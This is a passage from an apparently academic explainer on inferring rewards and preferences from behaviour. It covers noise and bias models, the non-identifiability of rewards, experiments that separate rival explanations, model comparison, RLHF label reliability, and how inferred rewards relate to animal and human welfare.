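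Suppose a jay with β = 1 values peanuts one unit above raisins, but picks at random for its first 100 choices and only then takes peanuts 73% of the time. An observer will infer a difference of about 0.47 after 200 choices and about 0.88 after 1,000. An observer who could tell when the jay had finished learning would estimate the difference more accurately by dropping the first 100 choices.

The guarantee has conditions that animal data may not meet. The observer must know β, and the guarantee applies only once the agent has tried every option. It is also weak if any option is rare. The invented animal never took C, so the method would give no information about a menu that included C. The theory also doesn't cover agents like the starlings that chose early information and became more consistent with practice while getting less food.

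### When a bias reveals more than good choices

The no-regret result implies that excellent choices can be poor evidence about rewards. Chan, Critch and Dragan found in *Human irrationality* (2021) that a biased person can reveal more about their rewards than a perfectly rational one, if the learner has the right model of the bias. They simulated people with different biases by changing the equation a planner uses to calculate each action's value, then compared what a learner could infer from each simulated person's behaviour.

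A rational agent may act in the same way under many different rewards. Suppose a raisin is worth 1 to a jay and a peanut is worth either 2 or 4, and the jay can have the raisin now or the peanut later. A perfectly patient jay that makes no errors will wait for the peanut in both cases, so a learner can't infer the peanut's value from its choice. A jay that counts delayed food at a third of its value will wait for a peanut worth 4, which counts as 1.33, but not for one worth 2, which counts as 0.67. A learner that knows about this bias can work out the peanut's value from a single choice.

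Chan and colleagues also found that mistaking a systematic bias for noise can be worse than not learning from the behaviour at all. For example, suppose the learner also thinks the peanut might be worth only 0.5, and considers all three values equally likely. The true value is 2, and the impatient jay takes the raisin ten times in a row. A learner who assumes Boltzmann choice with β = 1 and ignores the delay will become over 99.9% sure that the peanut is worth 0.5. It will give the true value a probability of about 0.02%, down from the 33% it would have kept by ignoring the jay.

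Even with the right model, a learner could not tell from the jay's ten raisins whether a peanut was worth 2 or 0.5, since the jay would refuse it either way. A bias is informative only where it makes behaviour depend on the size of the rewards. Impatience does this when the delayed food is worth about three times as much as the immediate food. Always taking the left-hand dish never does, and neither does the rule about C. A learner who knew that rule perfectly would therefore still not know how much the invented animal values A or B.

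## Telling the four explanations apart

Noise cannot explain why the invented animal chose differently in the two conditions, but hunger, environmental inference and a rule about item C each reproduce its totals. More choices in the same two conditions would make each fit more precise without showing which explanation is right. To tell them apart, an observer needs new conditions or evidence other than the animal's choices, and must still assume something about what the animal wants.

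### What choices alone cannot settle

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the behavioural model a "planner". A planner $p$ takes a reward $R$ and returns a policy, which specifies what the agent would do in every situation. They prove that any reward is compatible with any policy, given a suitable planner. The one-line proof is that, for any policy, some planner returns that policy whatever the reward is.

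For example, these three jays always take a peanut over a raisin:

| Value of a peanut | Value of a raisin | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | Take the option with the highest value |
| −2 | −1 | Take the option with the lowest value |
| 0 | 0 | Take peanuts out of habit |

The second jay is the first with both parts reversed. Any planner has a reverse, $-p$, which treats each reward as $p$ would treat its negative, so that

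$$(-p)(-R) = p(R).$$

The two minus signs cancel, even for biased planners. If an impatient jay that likes peanuts gives in to a nearby raisin, its reversed twin does too.

Watching the jays in more environments can remove other kinds of ambiguity. For example, an observer who has never seen a jay choose oats can offer it some to see whether it will. But the minus signs cancel in every environment, so no experiment on behaviour can distinguish the first jay from the second.

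A preference for simple explanations does not help either. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Reversing both adds only a few symbols to the program. A learner that always chose the shortest program might reject the reversed pair, but such a small difference in length can depend on the programming language.

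The simplest pairs also tend to be useless. One records the behaviour as the planner and sets the reward to zero, like the third jay. Another gives a reward of 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else, then assumes perfect maximisation. In a talk about the result, Armstrong said that the simplest explanations of human behaviour tend to be like "humans are fully rational", which implies that every decision a person makes is the best possible one. In an appendix, Mindermann and Armstrong show that counting a program's running time as well as its length does not solve the problem.

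They argue that a sensible account of a person must be longer than these because it specifies how biased the person is in each situation. For instance, it would have to explain why an irrelevant number seems to distort what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. This part of the argument is less secure than the algebra. A NeurIPS reviewer objected that the paper had not justified its assumption that the facts about bias are complex even for someone who knows all the behaviour, though the authors' reply convinced the reviewer. The reversed pair is a problem whether or not this assumption holds.

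Some ambiguity remains even when the learner knows the planner. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that sequences of actions don't reveal bonuses that later penalties cancel out, like those of the perch that rewarded a bird for landing and penalized it for leaving. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of travel research, warns that when a model omits part of the chooser's situation, the inferred reward can include the chooser's beliefs and constraints.

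Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They argue that people must share some of these assumptions, since people often agree about what others want. In a later post, *normative assumptions need not be complex*, Armstrong argues that a simple assumption can be enough to pick out a reasonable reward. For the three jays, the assumption that jays like food would be enough.

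### Facts from outside the choices

Evolution alone does not supply this assumption, because a bird that hated food would not necessarily starve. The second jay eats as well as the first and would leave as many offspring. Natural selection acts on what animals do, so it cannot distinguish between the two jays any better than an observer can. The learner must also assume that an animal's rewards roughly correspond to what helps it survive and reproduce.

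Mindermann and Armstrong doubt that this approach would work for people. It would require working out which environments human biases were suited to, and it assumes that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they say is certainly wrong. That assumption is much safer for a starling choosing between amounts of food than for a person choosing a career.

Once a learner has made that assumption, biological data can help determine quantities that the choices alone do not. Field studies can measure how long searches take and which foods occur together, which limits the possible values of γ. Body weight can serve as a proxy for hunger. Training records show which options an animal learned about while hungry, and what else was available at the time.

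The usual objection to adaptive explanations is that they are easy to invent. For example, Fawcett and colleagues describe a theory about animals that live in patches where conditions vary between generations. If offspring rarely leave their patch, selection favours pessimism, because one bad spell could wipe out the whole family line. If offspring spread widely and good conditions last, selection favours optimism, because descendants in good patches multiply quickly. A researcher who has already observed either bias can therefore use the theory to explain it.

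Fawcett and colleagues answer that a model must identify what makes a bias grow or shrink, and so which animals should show it most and when. If someone first measures how far offspring travel and how long conditions last, the theory predicts a particular bias, and observing the animals' behaviour could then show that the theory is wrong.

Comparing species is one way to test such predictions. For example, researchers have proposed that feeding ecology explains why some primates are more impulsive than others. However, Fawcett and colleagues note that related species may share a bias because they inherited the same nerves and hormones, and that selective reporting can distort the comparison. They also suggest experiments, though they did not run them. Researchers could expose groups of animals to environments that switch between rich and poor at different rates, then see whether the groups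 develop different biases. If animals cannot adjust within their lifetimes, researchers could let fruit flies or nematodes evolve under the different conditions.

The rule proposed by an adaptive explanation should also do better than simpler rules, which hunger-weighted learning failed to do in Halpern and Seeman's simulations. For the invented animal, a rule based on C does better than always eating A only if C matches the type of place more than 73% of the time. If a survey found a match of 60%, the adaptive explanation would be implausible, however well it fitted the 200 choices. A match of 90% would support it, but the experimenter would still have to show that the animal uses C in this way.

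### Changing one thing at a time

An experiment can separate the explanations by changing one possible cause while holding the others constant. Hunger is the best cause to start with, because its effects can look like those of the others and it is easy to control. The experimenter gives extra food outside the trials until the animal weighs the same in both conditions, much as Schuck-Paim and colleagues equalised their starlings' intake. If A's share is still 80% in one condition and 39% in the other, current hunger is not the cause. The animal should also be equally hungry during training, since hunger then can have a lasting effect on preference.

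If the gap disappears, hunger is the likely cause. The animal may want a large meal more when it is hungry, or it may treat its hunger as a sign that food is scarce. Feeding changes both, so this result wouldn't show which explanation is right.

The next step is to change how well the present options predict later ones. One group of animals could live in an equal mix of lean and rich stretches, where C appears in 90% of rich trays and 10% of lean ones. For a second group, C would appear equally often in both. In the first group, an animal that uses C to estimate the next search would take A from 77% of trays without C and 43% of trays with it. In the second group, C doesn't indicate whether a stretch is lean or rich, so the animal would take A from about 61% of trays either way. An animal with a fixed rule about C would respond to C the same way in both groups.

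The experimenter can then add C to the tray while searches still take 10 seconds, so that C no longer predicts shorter searches. An animal that has learned to use C as a forecast might switch to B at first, but it should return to A as it finds that searches are no shorter. An animal following a fixed rule would keep taking B.

However, persistence could also mean that evolution built the forecast in, so that experience cannot change it, as may have happened with the starlings and their lost chases. The experimenter can distinguish a built-in forecast from a bare rule by changing how much food A and B provide. A forecasting animal still weighs food against time, so its choices should depend on these amounts, whereas an animal that follows the rule ignores them.

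Varying the stakes is a simple version of this. If the experimenter doubles the food in both A and B but keeps handling times the same, the environmental model predicts that A's lead over B also doubles. In the lean condition, the lead should grow from 3 to 6 units and A's share should rise from 80% to 94%. In the rich condition, A's share should fall from 39% to 28%. The bare rule predicts no change in either condition, unless the animal also follows the rule more carefully when more food is at stake. The animal must not eat more overall during the test, or its hunger will change too.

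In people, raising the stakes often reduces errors very little. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2021) tested 1,236 college students in Nairobi for four common biases, including neglect of background probabilities and the influence of irrelevant numbers. They raised payments a hundredfold, to more than a month's income. At the highest payments, the students took 40% longer to respond, but their answers improved only slightly or not at all. A Boltzmann model with a fixed β predicts that such large rewards would remove almost all errors, so it would be a poor model of these biases. The students were evidently trying harder, which suggests that they did not know how to do better.

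Response times can help to separate carelessness from weak preference. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a model in which evidence builds up at random around a steady drift until it reaches a threshold for one option or the other. The drift equals the difference in reward, $r$, and the threshold, $a$, measures how cautious the chooser is. The model gives

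$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-2ar)}, \qquad \text{mean time} = \frac{a\tanh(ar)}{r}.$$

The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with β = 2$a$, so an observer can infer only the product of caution and preference from choices. Decision times depend on the two differently. Suppose two jays each take peanuts 73% of the time, but the first has preference $r = 1$ and caution $a = 0.5$, while the second has $r = 0.5$ and $a = 1$. The second jay will take four times as long to decide, excluding the time both need to see the food and move.

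Response times are especially useful when preferences are strong. An observer would need many choices to distinguish a jay that takes peanuts 99% of the time from one that takes them 99.9% of the time, because both make so few errors. If the jays are equally cautious, the second will decide in about a third less time. Sawarni and colleagues found that adding response times improved the rewards they inferred in tests that included preferences between images. But the drift may also be slow because the difference between the options is hard to see, and the formula does not apply if the animal's responses simply race each other.

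Tracking the animal's gaze would test the rule about C more directly. The rule fits the record only if the animal noticed C on 68% of rich trials. If looking at C is a good measure of noticing it, then under this rule A's share should be about 20% on trials where the animal looks at C and 80% on trials where it does not. Under the other explanations, looking at C should make little difference to A's share.

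### Predictions for a third condition

The experimenter could also train the animal with 5 seconds of search and no C. A forager that ate only A would then gain 10 units every 15 seconds, so γ is 0.67 and A is worth 1.67 more than B. With β = 0.46, the environmental model predicts that the animal will take A 68% of the time. The pooled noise model predicts 60%, as it always does, and the cue rule predicts 80% because C is absent.

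The hunger model's prediction depends on the animal's weight. If the weight is halfway between those of the first two conditions, the model predicts 62%, which is hard to tell from noise. If it is two-thirds of the way towards the lower weight, the model predicts 68%, the same as environmental inference. The experimenter can avoid both overlaps by feeding the animal until it reaches the weight it had after rich training, at which the hunger model predicts 39%.

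The table gives A's share of choices in each test, assuming that the animal has learned the search times and that value is proportional to food.

| Test | Noise | Hunger | Environmental inference | Rule about C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat both conditions at equal weight | 60% in both | Same in both | 80% lean, 39% rich | 80% lean, 39% rich |
| C predicts short searches | 60% with or without C | Same with or without C | 77% without C, 43% with | 80% without C, 39% with |
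| C predicts nothing | 60% with or without C | Same with or without C | 61% with or without C | 80% without C, 39% with |
| Add C in the lean condition | 60% | 80% at the same weight | 80%, perhaps after a temporary fall | 39%, and it persists |
| Double the food in A and B | 68% in both | 94% lean, 29% rich at the original weights | 94% lean, 28% rich | 80% lean, 39% rich |
| Search for 5 s without C, at the fed weight | 60% | 39% | 68% | 80% |

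Only the last row separates all four explanations, and two of its predictions are close. With a two-sided test at the 5% level, an 80% chance of telling 60% from 68% requires about 230 independent choices. If the animal decides only once every ten visits, that means about 2,300 visits. Telling 68% from 80% requires about 115 independent choices.

A shorter experiment could use 1 second of search without C. Environmental inference predicts 39% and noise still predicts 60%. About 45 independent choices could be enough to detect this difference. The experiment would be a good way to rule out noise and the rule about C. But the learner has already fitted the environmental model to choices made with 1-second searches, so a share of 39% would not show that the model is right about other search times.

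### Scoring models on new conditions

Researchers often compare models by fitting them to some of the data and testing their predictions on the rest. If they fitted each model to half of the invented animal's choices from each condition, the other half would contain roughly the same shares, 80% and 39%. This test would give evidence against the noise explanation, but it could not distinguish between the other three, because they all already fit those two numbers.

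Busemeyer and Wang (2000), in *Model Comparisons and Model Selections Based on Generalization Criterion Methodology*, explain why a larger sample does not solve this problem. As the sample grows, its two halves become nearly identical, so a model that fits one will almost certainly fit the other. They recommend holding out whole conditions instead. The researcher fits each model to some conditions, fixes its parameters, and scores its predictions for the others.

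Busemeyer and Wang illustrate this with invented shoppers, whose probability of buying a product rises with its usefulness along an S-shaped curve. They fitted several models to products with usefulness up to 3.5 and tested them on products between 3.5 and 5. A flexible cubic curve fitted the first group better than a slightly wrong S-shaped curve, with an error of 0.21 against 1.61. On the second group the cubic did worse, with an error of 9.56 against 3.64, because it turned downwards and so predicted that people would buy the most useful products less often.

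Their second example used simulated choices between gambles. A model with six adjustable numbers fitted the small and medium payoffs best. On large payoffs, however, its error was 74,216, compared with 6,420 for a crude model with one adjustable number and 272 for a model with two. The two-number model described the value of money wrongly, but it included the important fact that people find gambles harder to compare when the outcomes vary more.

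The method requires the fitted numbers to stay the same in the new condition. If the animal becomes more careful when searches are longer, the environmental model could fail the test even though its account of γ is right. The method cannot test a model that needs a new number for every condition. This rules out models based on an unmeasured hidden state, but not those based on measured hunger, because the same formula gives a prediction for any weight.

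Busemeyer and Wang also advise checking that the first conditions fix each model's numbers precisely enough. For the invented animal, 100 choices in each of the first two conditions are too few. The 95% ranges for the predictions at 5 seconds are about 53–66% for noise, 63–73% for environmental inference and 72–88% for the cue rule. These ranges overlap, so even a perfect measurement of the new share might not tell the three explanations apart. With 400 choices in each of those conditions, the ranges would shrink to about 56–63%, 66–71% and 76–84%, and would no longer overlap.

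New conditions can reveal differences that no amount of data from the old ones would show. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, describe an AI system that chooses between two treatments. It may hold either of two models of how the treatments interact with blood pressure. Both models imply that the first treatment works for 60% of patients and the second for 40%, and both match everything an observer can record. A new group of patients then takes another drug that fixes their blood pressure. The success rates for the first and second treatments become 80% and 20% under one model, but 40% and 80% under the other. An observer therefore cannot predict which treatment the system will pick, even knowing that it wants to cure patients and chooses as well as it can. The paper also shows that in other cases past behaviour rules out some choices in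 a new environment.

Before running an experiment, a researcher should simulate it. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, recommend generating artificial data from each model, fitting all the models to each data set, and counting how often the model that generated the data fits best. For 100 choices by the invented animal at 5 seconds, the results would be roughly as follows.

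| True model | Noise fits best | Environmental inference fits best | Cue rule fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 79% | 21% | 0% |
| Environmental inference | 15% | 76% | 9% |
| Cue rule | 0% | 8% | 92% |

If the three models are equally likely beforehand and environmental inference fits best, it has about a 72% chance of being the true model. With 400 choices, the true model would fit best at least 96% of the time. These figures are a best case, because they assume the researcher already knows each model's parameter values exactly.

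The chance that the winning model is the true one can depend a lot on which model wins. In an example by Wilson and Collins, five models of learning made 1,000 choices between two options. The most complex model won only 30% of the time when it was true, but it was the true model in 97% of its wins. The simplest model always won when it was true, but it also often won when other models were true, so it was the true model in only 54% of its wins. All the models were easier to tell apart when they made fewer random errors.

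This kind of check can separate a bias from a rational inference. *Effects of experiencing the COVID-19 pandemic on optimistically biased belief updating* simulated 12 models of how people revise their beliefs and could recover nearly all of them, including the two that best described the participants, an optimistically biased learner and a rational Bayesian. But Wilson and Collins point out that a comparison can find only the best of the models included in it. They advise checking that the winning model also reproduces patterns in the data that were not used to fit it.

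### When several models survive

Suppose the invented animal takes A in 64 of 100 choices at 5 seconds. Noise and environmental inference fit this almost equally well. If the learner reports only the better-fitting explanation, a difference of one or two choices will determine whether it concludes that A is 0.38 units better than B in every condition (with β = 1), or 3 units better in the lean condition and 1 unit worse in the rich one. It should report both possibilities until someone runs a better test.

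A learner can also do without a detailed behavioural model. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) assume only a limit on how much reward each agent loses through poor choices. For each of several agents with the same goal, they find every reward function under which the agent's loss stays within the limit. They then keep the reward functions that fit all the agents.

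For example, suppose values lie between 0 and 1, and a jay that takes peanuts 73% of the time loses at most 0.2 per choice on average. If raisins are better, it loses the difference on 73% of its choices, so they can be at most 0.27 better. If peanuts are better, it loses the difference on the other 27%, so they can be at most 0.74 better. A second jay with the same tastes takes peanuts 95% of the time and loses at most 0.05 per choice on average. This lowers the limit for raisins to 0.05 but leaves the limit for peanuts at 0.74.

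Kim and colleagues prove that adding agents can only shrink the set of possible rewards or leave it unchanged. The set always includes a reward that gives every option the same value, since no choice would then be worse than another, so they add further criteria to select a useful reward. The assumed limits on how much reward the agents lose also have to be right. The starlings that chose early information gave up 60% of their food, so a learner that assumed they would lose at most 10% of the available reward would have ruled out food as what they wanted.

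## Deciding what the recovered values may be used for

A reward inferred from an animal's choices can predict them perfectly and still be a bad guide to helping the animal. The fitted values may correspond to what natural selection favoured, such as survival or food per second, or to what the animal's own learning system pursues. A keeper may also read them as a measure of what is good for the animal. These three usually agree for a wild starling, since the bird wants food, needs it and will probably raise more young if it finds it. They can differ when people change the animal or its surroundings.

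### Hens that want too much food

The parents of meat chickens, known as broiler breeders, are an example. *The effect of feed and water provision strategies* explains that these birds are bred for strong appetite and fast growth because their offspring then yield more meat. The offspring live six to eight weeks, but the parents live 60 to 70 weeks, long enough for obesity to damage their bones, hearts and fertility.

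Unlimited food leads to lameness, heart failure, lower fertility and more deaths in broiler breeder hens, so farmers ration their feed. According to *Food restriction reduces neurogenesis in the avian hippocampal formation*, growing hens commonly get 33–40% of what they would eat if food were unlimited. These rationed hens forage more and put up with more unpleasantness to reach food, as hungry birds do. Researchers call this dilemma between hunger and poor health the Broiler Breeder Paradox.

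A learner who watched these hens work for food would infer a high reward for it, and would be right about what they pursue. A farmer could use that reward to predict what would happen if a feeder jammed open. A biologist who wanted to explain the hens' appetite would need to know that selection favoured hens whose offspring grew more meat. The hens reproduce less well when they eat freely, as *Identification of key genes and molecular mechanisms associated with low egg production* notes, so food intake is a poor proxy for fitness here.

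A vet who wanted to help the hens could not simply maximise the inferred reward, because that would make them ill. The vet could not ignore it either, because *Welfare of broilers on farm* treats prolonged hunger as a welfare problem in itself. It also reports that farmers restrict feed most severely for the fastest-growing birds, so a slower-growing breed might do more for the hens' welfare than any change to the ration.

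What an animal pursues can also differ from what it enjoys. In *Low resting metabolic rate and increased hunger*, Labradors with a gene deletion spent longer trying to reach a sausage sealed in a plastic box, but the deletion did not increase their liking for food. Eating more would not have been good for them either. *A biological age based on common clinical markers predicts health trajectory* describes an experiment with 48 Labradors in which dogs fed 75% of their partners' calories stayed leaner and lived 1.8 years longer.

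*Wanting what hurts* describes a more extreme case. Researchers stimulated part of rats' brains whenever the rats touched an electrified rod. The rats kept returning to the rod despite many painful shocks, and even climbed over a large obstacle to reach it. An observer who didn't know about the stimulation would infer a reward for electric shocks.

### What can be measured apart from choices

Huneman and Martens (2017) point out in *The behavioural ecology of irrational behaviours* that biologists can measure fitness objectively by counting offspring, whereas utility refers to an agent's subjective state and economists usually derive it from preferences. This gives fitness a major advantage as a standard for judging choices. If a bird consistently eats gravel, an economist who knows only its choices has to conclude that it likes gravel, but a biologist can show that it is choosing badly.

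Behavioural ecologists rarely measure fitness directly. Huneman and Martens note that ecologists use a proxy, such as net energy intake. The hens show how a proxy can fail. Even with a perfect count of offspring, a researcher could not tell what an animal is pursuing, because the count would not distinguish the jay that likes peanuts from its reversed twin.

Claims about welfare also need their own evidence. *Implications of stress for animal welfare and animal-based research* warns that an animal may not know what is good for it in the long term, and recommends combining several kinds of assessment, including physical health. *Assessing Affective State in Laboratory Rodents to Promote Animal Welfare* adds that an animal that prefers an item does not necessarily suffer without it. For example, a mouse's preference for one toy over another is weak evidence that it would miss either.

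People can say how they feel, and their answers do not always match their choices. Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, gave people a task in which the size of a reward and the chance of getting it varied independently. Surprises about the chance of winning, which helped people learn the task, affected their choices and their happiness. Reward size also affected their choices, but getting a larger reward than expected did not make them happier.

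A learner using the fitted rewards to make these people happy would therefore put too much weight on the size of each prize. Welfare includes more than momentary happiness, since money won today can pay for something important next month. But *The pursuit of happiness* describes how people get used to better circumstances and compare what they have with what they want, which can leave them miserable even when things are going well.

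### When people learn from the menu

It is also unclear whether inconsistent human choices are mistakes. *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* discusses an experiment in which people chose between gambles such as an 83% chance of $12 and a 67% chance of $15, both worth about $10 on average. Sometimes the menu also included a decoy with a lower probability and a lower payoff than the first gamble (a 78% chance of $10), and at other times one that was worse than the second gamble in both ways (a 62% chance of $13). In about 20% of cases, people chose the first gamble when the first decoy was present and the second gamble when the second decoy was present.

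The paper explains this with a model of someone who makes arithmetic errors when estimating each gamble's average value, but can see which gambles have better odds and which have bigger prizes. The best choice uses both kinds of information. In simulations, choosers who used both earned more than those who relied on their estimates alone, and also showed the decoy effect. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the errors from the estimates.

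Farmer, Warren and colleagues (2016), in *The Effect of Expected Value on Attraction Effect Preference Reversals*, give a simpler argument for why a decoy is informative. Call the gamble that beats the decoy in both respects the target, and the other one the competitor. The target must be worth more than the decoy, which leaves three possible orders of value:

- target, decoy, competitor
- target, competitor, decoy
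- competitor, target, decoy

The target beats the competitor in two of the three orders, so someone who knows nothing else should choose the target. This treats the three orders as equally likely, which they need not be. If the odds and prizes are independent and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and some maximum, the target is better five times in six, compared with one in two without the decoy.

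This reasoning works only if the gambles are a fair sample of what is available. In the experiments, researchers placed the decoy deliberately, so it gave no information about which gamble was better. The participants may have been using a rule that works well in other settings, like an animal that treats C as a sign that food is plentiful when it is scarce in the laboratory.

Farmer and colleagues tested whether decoys could lead people to choose a worse gamble. When the gambles were described in writing, the decoy shifted choices if one gamble was worth 20% more than the other, but not if it was worth four times as much. So people sometimes give up expected winnings because of a decoy. However, the participants received course credits for taking part, so they had little reason to calculate carefully.

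Beliefs can account for another kind of reversal more directly. Psychologists asked people to set salaries for two programmers. One had written 10 programs in an unfamiliar language, and the other had written 70 but had lower grades. People who saw both offered more to the one who had written 70, but among people who saw only one, those who saw the programmer with 10 offered more. They may have thought 10 programs was a lot because they didn't know how many was normal.

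The psychologists then asked how much experience was typical, and the answers depended on which programmers people had seen. When they gave these estimates to new participants, who each judged one programmer, the same reversal appeared, so the change in beliefs was enough to produce it. A learner should model those beliefs instead of inferring that how much employers value experience changes with the number of applicants.

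### Labels that people do not recognise

Other evidence suggests that some recorded preferences have little basis. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to each compare 20 pairs of chatbot answers, as raters do when developers train language models. After some choices, participants saw the answer they had selected and were asked why it was better. On four of the 20 trials, they instead saw the answer they had rejected, under a heading that identified it as their choice.

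People noticed 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 participants missed all four of their swaps. Psychologists call this choice blindness. One participant chose an answer that explained why Lucifer is associated with the planet Venus. When the page showed the other answer instead, the participant praised it for being specific and accurate, although it contained factual errors.

| What people wrote after a swap | Number of 200 |
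|---|---|
| Said that this was not the answer they had chosen | 18 |
| Gave reasons that fitted the answer they had really chosen | 69 |
| Gave reasons that fitted the substituted answer | 42 |
| Gave reasons too vague to match to either | 71 |

Only about a fifth of the explanations clearly defended the wrong answer. More than a third fitted the original choice, so those people had remembered something about it even though they did not report a swap. Wu also did not ask anyone to make the same choice again. Someone could forget which of two unfamiliar texts they picked and still pick the same one the next day. Repeating pairs within a session, as Birnbaum did with gambles, would be a better test of whether the preferences were stable.

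The participants agreed with the labels already in the data set only 56.1% of the time, when chance would give 50%, which also suggests that many of the preferences were weak. Differences in taste could explain some of the disagreement, but a learner with one label per pair could not distinguish them from indecision.

Wu then studied how unreliable labels affect a fitted reward. Swapping 10% of the training labels at random reduced a small reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, but swapping about 16% was enough to halve the average gap between its scores for preferred and rejected answers. Halving the gap for a larger model took about 33%. A developer who checked only accuracy could easily miss that the gap had shrunk.

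Swapped labels did more harm when the answers were close. With 30% of the labels wrong, the small model reversed 40% of its preferences when the errors fell on the closest pairs and 23% when they fell on the clearest pairs. This is worrying because people are probably least sure of their choices between close answers.

Replacing the human raters with language models would have created a different problem. Wu tested 15 models, all since surpassed by newer ones, and nine almost always objected when falsely told they had chosen the other answer. But when the experimenter described their choice correctly and urged them to reconsider, the typical model changed its answer 91% of the time.

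### Keep it, correct it or change the question

Some inconsistencies in an animal's choices are part of its preference. *Behavioral Methods for Severity Assessment* describes an experiment in which Dawkins let hens choose between a cage with litter but no food and a wire-floored cage with food. They normally preferred the cage with litter, but hens that had gone without food preferred the one with food. A learner that averaged these choices would miss the useful fact that hens want litter once they have eaten.

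*Learning What to Want* goes further and argues that value itself depends on the options present. It proposes showing people the original pair again after a decoy has changed their preference. If people learned something lasting about the options from the decoy, the new preference should remain. If value depends on the options present, the old preference should return, and the decoy should change it again next time. The paper cites evidence that decoys work repeatedly. This counts against lasting learning, but a decoy would also be useful each time to someone who makes new arithmetic errors each time.

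Anyone who treats context effects as part of a person's preferences must still decide which context to act on. An assistant that ordered *Economist* subscriptions for people would have to choose between the preferences they show when the menu includes the decoy and those they show when it doesn't, and the publisher would have a financial interest in that choice.

Correcting the inconsistency makes most sense when the goal is clear. A person who wants money and takes the worse gamble because of a decoy would probably welcome help working out which gamble is better. But the learner needs a normative assumption to tell which part of the behaviour is the mistake, and a bad assumption can make things worse. For instance, a learner that treated the salary reversal as random error and averaged the offers would discard a reasonable response to new information.

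A third approach is to change how people express their preferences. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this with a game in which a vehicle loses a point per move, gains a point per coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. People compared short stretches of driving. A learner could assume that people prefer the stretch with the higher score, or the one with less regret, meaning the one closer to the best possible play.

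These assumptions can rank the same two stretches of driving differently. A vehicle ten moves from its goal could spend three moves collecting a coin and end up 11 moves away, or drive three moves straight towards the goal. The detour scores higher, at −2 against −3. But the final totals would be 37 and 40, so the detour has a regret of 3 and the direct stretch has none. A learner who made the wrong assumption would infer the wrong reward from the same answer.

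The attraction of this approach is that developers would not need a perfect model of how people answer, if people could learn to answer in the way the model assumes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared several ways of influencing them:

| Intervention | People per group | Moved answers towards score? | Moved answers towards regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the score or regret of each stretch | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
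| Teach people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach it, then switch to a new game | 10 | Yes | No |
| Change only the question | 9 | Slightly | No clear effect |

In the last experiment, the neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved answers slightly towards the score, while asking which reflected "better decision-making" had no statistically significant effect. In a version of the game with random tunnels, a question aimed at a third measure moved answers significantly towards regret instead. Closer agreement with the intended measure did not always give better rewards. After people learned to judge by score, the rewards inferred from their answers performed comparatively poorly.

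Displaying the score or regret worked well, but it requires already knowing the reward, which outside an experiment is what we are trying to infer. The researchers had also taught everyone what each event in the game was worth, so they could change how people expressed a known reward without changing the reward itself. A person comparing two unfamiliar chatbot answers may have no settled view, and a leading question could then help create the preference it was meant to measure. In that case, good agreement with the behavioural model would be evidence that the training had worked, but only weak evidence of what the person values.

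Some inconsistencies also remain when the format changes. People often choose the bet with the better odds but put a higher price on the bet with the bigger prize. *Easier comparison of bets in evaluation does not reduce classical preference reversals* reports that making the bets easier to compare did not reduce this pattern. It also suggests asking which ordering is more relevant to the decision at hand. Someone who wants to give a friend a bet to play might use the friend's choices, while someone buying a bet from the friend needs to know the price the friend puts on it.

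How the learner should treat inconsistent choices therefore depends on their cause. If the person's or animal's needs change, the learner should keep the difference. If a false belief changes the choice, the learner can model the belief and, with people, correct it by supplying the facts. If repeated questions produce no stable answer, the learner should report that rather than force the answers onto a scale. Changing the question is most useful for identifying the cause. Experimenters do something similar when they equalise hunger before offering animals the same foods again.

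### Why "adaptive" does not mean "endorsed"

Even if an adaptive explanation accounts for why a rule spread, whoever has the rule would not necessarily stand by its results today. The starlings that chose early information gave up most of their food, the kind of failure in a new environment that Houston and colleagues warned about. A person who discovered that a habit was costing them most of their income would probably want to change it, however well it had served their ancestors.

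A rule can be bad for some of the individuals that follow it even in the environment where it evolved. *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* shows how behaviour can be irrational for an individual but not for the population. In an invented example, birds nest either in a valley or on a ridge. In an average of three years out of four, each valley nest produces three young and the ridge nests fail. In the other years, the valley floods and only the ridge nests succeed, with three young each.

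A bird that wanted as many young as possible would always choose the valley. But a family line that always did so would die out in the first flood. A line grows fastest over many generations when each bird has a 75% chance of choosing the valley. The birds that choose the ridge can expect 0.75 young each instead of 2.25. Selection would favour the rule that leads to this choice, but an adviser who cared about one of those birds would tell it to move to the valley.

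The opposite mistake is to correct every rule that seems to leave an animal worse off. Before overriding a rule, a keeper should check that the environment has changed and that the animal is in fact worse off by the standard that matters, whether that is food, health or comfort.

### What to report with an inferred reward

Anyone who publishes inferred rewards should state the behavioural model, the rival models that also fit, the conditions that the data cover and the intended use. For the invented animal, a report based on the environmental model might say:

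| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Behavioural model | Boltzmann choice with β = 0.46. The animal values food and subtracts the cost of handling time, at 0.5 units per second after lean training and 1 after rich training. A is worth 3 units more than B in the first case and 1 unit less in the second. |
| Rivals | Hunger and a fixed rule about C fit the same totals. The hunger model gives different values, and the rule gives none. A single scale with random errors does not explain the switch. |
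| Conditions covered | 100 choices with 10 seconds of search and 100 with 1 second. C was present only in the second set. Nobody recorded hunger or varied the amounts of food. |
| Intended use | Predicting choices between A and B in these two conditions. The data do not show which food is better for the animal's health. |

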